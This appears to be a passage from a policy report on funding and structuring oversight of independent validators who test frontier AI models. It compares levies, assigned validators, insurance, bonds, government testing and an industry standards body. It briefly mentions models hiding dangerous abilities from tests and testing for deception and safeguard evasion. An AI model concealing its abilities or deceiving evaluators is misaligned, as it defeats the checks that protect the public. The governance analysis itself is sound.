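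Journalists and outside researchers can also provide evidence without official permission. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a Czech notified body willing to approve it. This was in effect a seeded test of both the notified body and the authority supervising it. Researchers who attack released models can also reveal false passes, though they can't examine models that developers use only internally.

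These safeguards are weakest when one political party or industry can influence several institutions at once. The president appoints the SEC's members, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets the SEC remove PCAOB members without giving a reason. A Congress that wants less regulation may not ask why deficiency rates have fallen. State officials and foreign regulators would be harder to influence all at once, provided they had their own access to the evidence.

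These checks also fail if everyone relies on the same inadequate tests. If no known method can detect whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, the validator, the oversight body and the legislature's auditors could all examine the model honestly and still be wrong.

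## What would a body that checks validators cost, and who should pay?

A body that oversaw five validators and six developers would cost roughly $22 million a year, mostly for staff. A compulsory levy on the developers is probably the best way to pay for it, with tax money to cover the first year or two. Neither the American laws passed in 2026 nor the FRONTIER Act provides money for this work.

### What checking adds to a rule

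Doubling a fine costs a legislature nothing, whereas repeating an assessment takes staff, but doubling the fine also does much less to deter false passes. In the earlier example, a validator loses an average of $10 million by reporting a serious flaw, because it has an even chance of losing a client worth $20 million. The table compares that loss with the expected cost of a false pass, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the sum of the fine and the lost business.

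| Policy | Chance of discovery | Fine | Expected cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks | 5% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Few checks, double the fine | 5% | $40 million | $3 million |
| Repeat one assessment in four | 22.5% | $20 million | $9 million |
| Repeat one in four, double the fine | 22.5% | $40 million | $13.5 million |

Only the last policy makes a false pass more expensive than an honest report, mostly because of the repeats. The 22.5% chance of discovery is based on the second team finding 90% of the flaws the validator passed. If it found only 30%, the chance would be 7.5% and a false pass would cost $3 million, no more than with the doubled fine alone. Funding for checks is therefore worth little unless it pays for people who are good at finding flaws.

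The benefits are hard to compare directly with the cost. A $22 million body would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 2.2 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.022 points. Nobody could measure a change as small as 0.022 points, so the argument for funding depends mostly on incentives. New York City's hiring law shows the risk of weak checking, since the city's enforcers missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found.

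### The money on offer

The most generous American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Section 102 authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The money would also have to cover 27 duties, of which licensing and disciplining validators is one. Others include detecting synthetic content and tracking foreign competitors.

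The draft's second source of money, fees, is better suited to oversight. CAISI could charge validators and large developers enough to recover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. It could also set pay outside the usual federal scales and offer technical experts up to the vice president's salary. But the whole section would expire three years after enactment, so CAISI would be recruiting experts to an office that might soon lose its legal basis.

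The FRONTIER Act authorises no money and grants no special hiring powers. The only fee in the US House of Representatives text covers the cost of registering large developers and publishing a list of them. Developers wouldn't have to pay it until a year after enactment, six months after the rules for licensing validators are due.

Officials could get some assessments repeated without a budget by using their power to order extra ones, but the bill doesn't settle who would pay for them. If the developer paid, it would probably be hiring the team that rechecks its validator.

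California will charge AI auditors an annual registration fee under AB 1405. The money goes into a dedicated fund, but according to the digest that CalMatters reproduces, the agency can spend it only when the legislature appropriates it. Legislators could therefore leave the registry short of staff even while auditors pay for it. The fee is meant to support a registry, which costs much less than repeating audits.

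### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI already tests frontier models, so it is the obvious source of federal expertise. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, including part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the regular appropriation was $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years. At IFP's estimate of staff and other costs, $15 million would support about 33 people.

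CAISI may get more money. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for it. Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though he told a hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its present duties and $84 million to carry them out in full. Neither estimate includes the cost of overseeing validators.

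Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute, relative to the size of its government, than the United States spends on CAISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match that proportion, almost 57 times CAISI's budget.

A larger appropriation would let CAISI hire more testers, but it wouldn't let them publish a finding that the White House disliked. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its test results. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there from CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for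 AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny", with no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

### How the PCAOB collects its money

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, gets most of its income from a levy. Listed companies pay in proportion to their market value, and brokerage firms pay a smaller share. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts the 2026 levy at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. The audit firms that the PCAOB inspects don't pay the levy.

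PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* gives a budget of $362.1 million and a projected year-end staff of 817. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board wants slightly less for 2027. Each employee costs about $330,000. In 2025 the PCAOB spent a little over $400,000 per audit it reviewed, a figure that includes the cost of all its other work. Overseeing AI validators would cost more per assessment, because repeating tests takes longer than reading files and the fixed costs would be spread over far fewer assessments.

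Because of the levy, the PCAOB doesn't have to ask Congress for money every year, but the SEC must approve both its budget and the levy. Under pressure from the SEC, the levy fell from $375.9 million in 2025. The board had proposed cutting its members' salaries by 20%, but CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports final cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the others. Those salaries had been as high as $672,676, partly to attract experts from the private sector.

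SEC chair Paul Atkins defends this control. He says the levy "functions as a tax" and calls oversight of the PCAOB a check on its considerable power over audit firms (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). His point is fair, since a body that can set its own tax has little reason to economise. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member complained that a former chair had increased the number of deputy general counsel from one to three. But whoever approves the budget can also weaken inspections without changing any rules.

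### A budget for six developers and five validators

Suppose six developers each need two assessments a year, and the oversight body fully repeats three of the 12 with a different team. It also repeats a few randomly chosen experiments from each of the other nine. Staff work 48 weeks a year.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Full repeats | Three a year; eight people for 12 weeks each | 6 |
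| Partial back-checks | Nine a year; four people for four weeks each | 3 |
| Licensing and inspection | One person for each validator | 5 |
| Seeded tests | A small team to plant flaws and score the results | 4 |
| Incidents and complaints | Enough to handle two cases at once | 3 |
| Legal work and publication | Sanctions, appeals and redactions | 4 |
| Security and computer systems | Cover for one secure site | 3 |
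| Management and administration | One for every seven other staff | 4 |
| **Total** | | **32** |

A full repeat would take 96 person-weeks. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks for a single question, so 96 would cover three or four questions of similar difficulty.

The next table uses IFP's figures for pay, overheads and outside contracts. IFP's figure of $350,000 per person covers a salary of about $195,000 plus benefits and support costs. The computing and security figures are guesses, though a full repeat would probably need more than the $400,000 worth of tokens that METR used on the Hugging Face hack.

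| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 32 people at $350,000 | $11.2 million |
| Overheads | 10% of staff costs | $1.1 million |
| Outside specialists | 10% of staff costs and overheads | $1.2 million |
| Computing | $1 million per full repeat, $200,000 per partial back-check, $1 million for seeded tests | $5.8 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | One site | $3 million |
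| **Total** | | **About $22 million** |

Pay has the largest effect on the total. The table below doubles one assumption at a time.

| Doubled assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| Cost per member of staff | $36 million |
| Number of developers | $31 million |
| Share of assessments fully repeated | $27 million |
| Staff time for each full repeat | $25 million |
| Computing for each full repeat | $25 million |
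| Premises and equipment | $25 million |

Doubling the number of developers adds only about $9 million, because much of the cost is fixed. Computing is the hardest item to predict. If each full repeat used $5.5 million of computing, which is possible if models have to work for days on each test, it would add as much to the total as doubling pay. Developers could supply free tokens, as Anthropic did for METR, but the oversight body would then depend on the companies whose approvals it was checking. A law could require developers to provide the computing power, so that they couldn't withdraw it after a critical finding.

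Checking validators could cost more than the audits they perform. Brundage and colleagues priced a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so 12 of them might cost only $12 million. Spending more than that on checking would be absurd for a routine product, but it is easier to justify when one false pass could contribute to mass deaths. The cost of checking would also fall relative to the cost of audits as audits became more thorough.

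### Four ways to pay

The six developers could easily afford a $22 million levy. If each only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for very large developers, they would together spend $20 billion a year on AI development, and the levy would take about 11 cents of every $100. Basing the levy on this spending would give the oversight body the same income whether it upheld a validator's approval or exposed a false pass.

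A levy would still give the payers some influence. The PCAOB collects from many companies, but here one developer might supply 40% of the money. That developer couldn't legally withhold payment, but it could lobby whoever approved the budget. Legislators could limit this by fixing the levy formula in law, approving budgets for several years at a time and requiring a minimum number of repeats each year. The minimum would make it obvious if a budget was too small to pay for them.

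Funding the oversight body through fees on validators would cause serious problems, even though it seems fair to charge the firms being supervised. An equal split of $22 million would cost each of the five validators about $4.4 million a year, and a small firm with one client might not earn that much. Validators that could afford the fee would pass it on to developers. The oversight body would also lose a fifth of its income whenever it revoked a licence, until it could raise the other four validators' fees. A modest application fee would avoid most of these problems but wouldn't pay for back-checks.

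Taxes would spread the cost across the public, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and no developer could claim to be funding the oversight body. But an annual appropriation has to compete with legislators' other spending priorities. CAISI received the same $10 million for three years while the models it had to test became far more capable. If the body sat inside a government department, neither a levy nor taxes would protect its staff from political orders. That protection depends more on the body's legal status and the rules for dismissing its leaders.

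Philanthropists can act faster than a legislature, and they already support Fathom and AVERI. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could support CAISI's parent agency. IFP favours using such a foundation for fellowships and partnerships but says Congress would still need to fund CAISI's core work. Donors can stop giving at any time, and some of the richest people interested in AI safety may own shares in developers. Donations are therefore better suited to research on new tests, which anyone can examine, than to inspections that might embarrass a donor's company.

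Tax money would still be useful at the start, because officials need staff to judge the first applications before a levy is in place. A government could lend the oversight body its first year's budget and recover the money from developers later.

### Objections to spending the money

Most repeats of a competent validator's work would only confirm it, and each would take up the time of the developer's engineers, who would have to help a second team get access. The oversight body could reduce this burden by doing fewer full repeats for validators with good records. It shouldn't stop doing repeats entirely, because a validator that knew nobody would recheck its work would have the same incentives as it would without oversight.

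The shortage of experts is a harder problem. The 18 people in the worked budget who would repeat assessments, inspect validators and run seeded tests need much the same skills as the validators' own staff. At METR's pace, with three questions in each assessment, validators would need about 20 people to assess six developers twice a year. The oversight body would therefore nearly double the demand for these specialists, and could make the validators' assessments worse by hiring the best assessors.

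Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Short postings would spread experience between government and industry, but they would also recreate the conditions behind the KPMG scandal, in which former PCAOB employees helped their new firm obtain inspection plans. The oversight body could borrow university researchers for individual repeats, and could bar its permanent staff from joining a validator for a year after they leave. It would probably have to pay staff more to accept that restriction, which is another reason to expect the total to be closer to $36 million than $22 million.

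Oversight could also drive out small validators even if they paid no fees. A firm with ten employees might need one of them full time to organise records, answer draft findings and prepare for seeded tests. The FRONTIER Act's proposed yearly report on validators might reveal this problem but wouldn't fix it. Officials could supply free software for keeping records and let small firms qualify for a single area of risk. They shouldn't excuse small firms from back-checks, because a firm that depends on one client has the strongest reason to please it.

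A more basic objection is that the government could use the same money to test the models itself. According to IFP, CAISI could run its core tests for biological, cyber and other critical risks on new American and foreign models for $26 million. Officials would have their own evidence about every important release, instead of fully checking a quarter of the validators' work.

Part of the example budget already pays for this kind of evidence, because when the government fully repeats an assessment, it tests the developer's model and safeguards itself. If developers have to hire validators, repeating a sample of the validators' assessments also helps officials judge whether to trust the rest. If hiring a validator is voluntary and few developers do it, there will be little to recheck, and the $22 million would be better spent on direct tests.

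## Could another arrangement remove the conflict of interest?

A public office could remove most of the conflict by assigning validators to developers and paying them from a levy, because a developer could no longer replace a validator that wrote a strict report. The main alternatives are compulsory insurance, liability for validators, and testing by government or a single central body. Each changes a different incentive, and none would work well alone against catastrophic risks.

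### Assigned validators, paid from a pool

Every large developer would pay a levy into a common fund. A public office would choose each developer's validator by lot from those with a suitable licence, appoint it for a fixed term, such as three years, and pay it from the fund at a set rate. The developer couldn't refuse the appointment. Only the office could end the appointment early, and it would have to publish its reasons.

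In the earlier example, a validator that reported a serious flaw had a 50% chance of losing a client worth $20 million. Assigning validators to developers would bring that chance close to zero, so even a small risk of discovery would make a false pass unprofitable. Assigned auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly, although they were also paid better and their work was regularly rechecked. Nobody has yet tried assigning validators to AI developers.

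The levy would be affordable. A year's assessments, estimated earlier at $12 million, and an oversight body, at $22 million, would cost $34 million in total. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers is $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Six developers at that threshold would spend about $20 billion a year between them, so the levy would take about 17 cents of every $100. The fund should also cover computing, since a developer that gives a validator free tokens could withdraw them. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

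Assignment gives validators a new reason to please the office that assigns them. Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with an important company could give more work to lenient validators, so they should assign work by drawing lots in public. A validator with a guaranteed fee could also save money by doing less, so back-checks would still be necessary. Assessors who hope for a job at the developer would still have a conflict of interest under assignment.

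### Assignment when few validators are qualified

Suppose six developers need assessments and only three validators are qualified. One validator's founder used to work for developer A, and another validator has sold consulting services to developer B. After ruling out those pairings, the office has two candidates for A, two for B and three for each of the others. It can still draw lots, but each validator will soon have worked with every developer it is allowed to assess.

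Rotation is still worthwhile, because a new team may notice what the old one had stopped looking for. It shouldn't be too frequent, though. METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic, so a new validator could spend much of its first half-year learning how a company works. A three-year term would allow six assessments at the FRONTIER Act's minimum pace, and the office could stagger the terms so that only two developers changed validators each year. Each new validator should re-examine its predecessor's last approval. Three firms that keep replacing each other may be tempted to overlook each other's mistakes, so government testers or a university should also repeat some of the work.

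For some risks there may be only one qualified validator. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and advise each auditor to concentrate on one or two fields. The office could therefore split an assessment between, for example, a biology firm, a cybersecurity firm and a firm that examines the company's governance, and make one of them responsible for the whole report.

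If only one firm could assess biological risks, its blind spots would affect the assessment of every developer, and it could demand a high price. The office could pay it for documented costs plus a fixed margin, and have government scientists repeat its most important experiments. The office could also pay a second firm to work alongside the first until it was good enough to qualify. This would be expensive at first, but otherwise the office would never have another firm to appoint.

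### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of facing a claim for the full amount. An insurer needs to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If it misjudges the chance as 0.2% and charges $2 million, it loses an average of $8 million a year. A validator that made the same mistake would keep its whole fee unless somebody discovered it.

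Developers could still shop around for the cheapest insurer, which may be the one that most underestimates the risk. That insurer would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and by then the managers who set the price might have left. Insurance regulators reduce this danger by making insurers hold capital against large losses, but nobody requires AI validators to do the same.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers have made other industries safer. They can require safety standards, inspect customers and charge careful ones less. American insurers funded early standards for electrical equipment and crash ratings for cars. In the 1970s, insurers of nuclear plants estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. The insurers were roughly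 right. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the research came first. The nuclear example is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger with little data, but reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

Many insurers want less exposure to AI risk. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Most of the exclusions affect businesses that use AI, but developers also struggle to get enough cover, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. If a law required developers to carry $1 billion of cover, they might be unable to buy it.

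### Losses that insurance wouldn't reach

Even a $1 billion policy would be far too small for the worst cases. In the earlier example, a model might help terrorists kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. The $50 million safeguard would halve the 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, preventing an expected $5 billion in losses. But it would save an insurer with a $1 billion limit only $500,000 on average, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

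CSIS warns that one faulty AI model could also cause thousands of claims from unrelated customers at once, which would defeat the usual method of spreading risk across many policies. It suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents, in which operators buy private insurance and then share the cost of larger losses. If taxpayers cover losses beyond that, however, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

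A risk-based fee would restore some of that incentive. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers pay for each large training run, with the fee depending on the effective computing power used. Computing power is easy to measure, but if it were the only factor, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount.

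Developers could also insure each other through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how each firm would then gain from making the whole industry safer, for example by sharing safety tools, because it would have to help pay for its rivals' catastrophes. Trout argues in the 2026 article that a mutual can be independent enough to supervise its members, because no single company controls the board. A mutual with six members seems less likely to be that independent than one with sixty. The six might all prefer loose standards, and each would be reluctant to let its rivals' insurer see its secrets. But a mutual would be more independent than a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If the law accepted captives, the largest developers could again choose who evaluates them.

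Insurance against lawsuits also works only if someone can win a lawsuit. If a terrorist group used a model to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model it was, and a court might blame only the terrorists. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Insurers can also gain from hiding evidence. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes no-fault liability, under which a developer would pay for certain catastrophes even if it had not been careless. This would help only when investigators could identify the model.

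Insurance and validation can support each other for more ordinary harms. CSIS says insurers have retreated largely because they can't easily see how customers use AI or whether their safeguards exist. It recommends licensing IVOs to supply that information. An insurer that hired the validator would want accurate reports about any loss it would have to cover, much as clothing brands do when they pay for factory audits.

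### Making validators liable

Instead of having the validator insure the developer, a law could let victims sue the validator for a negligent approval. Victims would have to show that the validator took less care than a competent one would have, and that this contributed to the harm. Unlike a penalty for deliberate false passes, this liability would also cover a validator that avoided looking for flaws. Congress would have to remove most of the immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

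Lawsuits are slow, though, and they usually need a victim. A Paris court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants eleven years after officials discovered the fraud. While there are so few accepted methods, judges would also struggle to say what a competent AI validator does. And few validators could afford to compensate the victims of a major disaster.

A bond would deal with the delay and, in part, with the risk that a validator can't pay what it owes. The validator would deposit money before it received a licence and lose it if the oversight body found a negligent approval. Officials could take the money on the basis of a back-check, before anyone was hurt. Any forfeited money should go to a fund for victims, so that the oversight body doesn't profit from finding fault.

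The bond might have to be large. Suppose a client is worth $20 million to the validator, a strict report has a 50% chance of losing that client, and officials discover 22.5% of false passes. The validator would need to risk $24 million on top of losing the client before an honest report became the cheaper choice. If the client pays $4 million a year and financing costs 10%, tying up $24 million would consume $2.4 million of the annual fee.

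Few small firms or nonprofits could afford the bond. The remaining validators would mostly be large accounting and consulting firms, which often want to sell developers other services. A guarantor could post the bond for a yearly fee, but it would have almost no track record by which to judge the validator. Professional liability insurance raises a similar problem, since insurers that exclude AI from other policies may not want to cover validators who approve AI systems.

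With assignment, a much smaller bond would be enough. If a strict report had only a 5% chance of costing the validator its $20 million of future work, honesty would cost it $1 million on average. Even with no bond, a false pass would cost it $4.5 million on average at the same discovery rate, if discovery ended its appointments. The office could then hold back 20% of each fee for two years and keep the money if the work proved negligent. On fees of $4 million a year, it would hold at most $1.6 million, which is enough to discourage careless work without excluding every small firm. Lawmakers could add liability up to a multiple of the annual fee, but unlimited liability would probably drive away the specialists they most need.

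### Government as the tester

The most direct way to avoid having developers hire their own validators is for government to test the models. The United States moved in this direction in June 2026, when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

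The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival has a strong reason to cooperate.

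Officials have no client to lose, but their political superiors may want to help one company or punish another. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this had happened. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Published criteria would let people compare how officials treated different companies.

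Some secrecy is unavoidable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The body's findings might also describe new ways to attack computers or make weapons. Officials could withhold those details and still publish the test method, the result and any disagreement among their experts. But a government that disliked the result could misuse this exemption from disclosure.

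Staffing is just as difficult. CAISI lost its director in July after about three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration had already replaced its first choice because that person once worked for Anthropic. Such a strict view of industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. A 30-day window makes the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most limited audit to take weeks to a few months.

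OpenAI's blueprint would strengthen CAISI and turn several states' AI rules into federal law, but would then override the states. That could give developers one competent examiner instead of many conflicting ones. It would also make the public more dependent on that examiner, because states would have less power to respond if it became lenient.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that Britain has its own testing regime through the AI Security Institute. Britain created the institute as a research body, not a regulator, so it relies on developers for access and can't block a release. Developers have less reason to press it for a favourable verdict because it doesn't sell or grant approvals. But a developer that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model. The institute may be most useful to other countries as a second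 opinion, because an American president can't dismiss its staff.

### Hassabis's testing body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something between a public agency and a private validator. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation overseen by the SEC that supervises American brokerage firms, which fund it. The federal government would oversee the new body, industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

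At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. This check could miss models that a company used only internally, because it applies to release.

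If there were only one testing body, developers couldn't shop for the most lenient, but they could leave as long as membership was voluntary. A body funded equally by three companies would lose a third of its income each time it drove one away, while a validator with ten equal clients would lose only a tenth. In Kahn's newsletter, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called for a precise plan to make the scheme mandatory, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

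FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted", it labelled none, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may incline it to find fault, but a former FINRA enforcement chief has also complained that fines are too low to change large firms' behaviour.

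The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests funding standards and testing equipment separately. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe", while developers could fund shared testing equipment. This would protect the most political decision, what counts as safe, from the influence of the companies it affects, but someone would still have to find the outside money.

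Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The companies have since dropped government oversight, an important part of the idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they intend to launch their own body without it by early 2027, after a draft White House order failed to win enough support.

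This body would set standards for testing and for certifying outside auditors, so developers would control the organisation that decides who is fit to judge them. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes of METR, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes would bring rare expertise, but would have to stay out of any decision about certifying METR.

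### Which arrangements fit together?

The starting dates in the table are rough estimates, except where an arrangement already exists or its organisers have announced a date.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the validator or tester? | Who pays? | Who loses if a false pass occurs? | Expertise needed | How soon could it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned validators | Public office, by lot where possible | Developers, through a levy | Validator, if checks expose it | Several validators, and officials who can judge them | Months for a voluntary pilot; one or two years after a law |
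| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer, which can choose a validator | Developer, through premiums | Insurer up to the policy limit; victims or taxpayers above it | Risk modelling and AI testing | Several years for large policies |
| Validator liability or bonds | Developer, unless an office assigns validators | Developer pays the fee; validator finances the bond | Validator, up to its assets or bond | Courts or officials who can recognise negligent work | With the first licences |
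| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | The public; officials may lose their jobs | A large public team | Already under way on a small scale |
| Hassabis's body | The body itself, once testing is mandatory | Mostly developers | The public; the body loses credibility | A large central team | Early 2027 for the companies' version; later for a mandatory one |

Assigning validators to developers, holding back a modest part of the validators' fees and having government back-check the results would complement each other. The validator wouldn't need to please the developer, would lose money for careless work and would face a real chance of being caught. Government testers could concentrate on repeating the most important experiments, which takes fewer people than examining every model from the start. Hassabis's body could write common tests for the validators, as long as it didn't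 also choose the validators or judge their performance.

Insurance could supplement this for harms that courts can trace and insurers can afford to cover. The insurer would receive the assigned validator's report and could pay for further tests, but couldn't replace the validator. For ordinary business software, the insurer could reasonably hire the validator itself. A broad safe harbour would undermine this arrangement, because an insurer has little reason to care about harms for which nobody can sue its customer.

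Officials may have to start with audit contracts that developers arrange themselves. Six companies signed a White House accord in September that included independent audits, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). They have since accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missing the deadline. The companies could limit these first contracts to a year and agree to let an outside office choose the next auditors by lot. That would test assigning auditors to companies before Congress had to pass a law.
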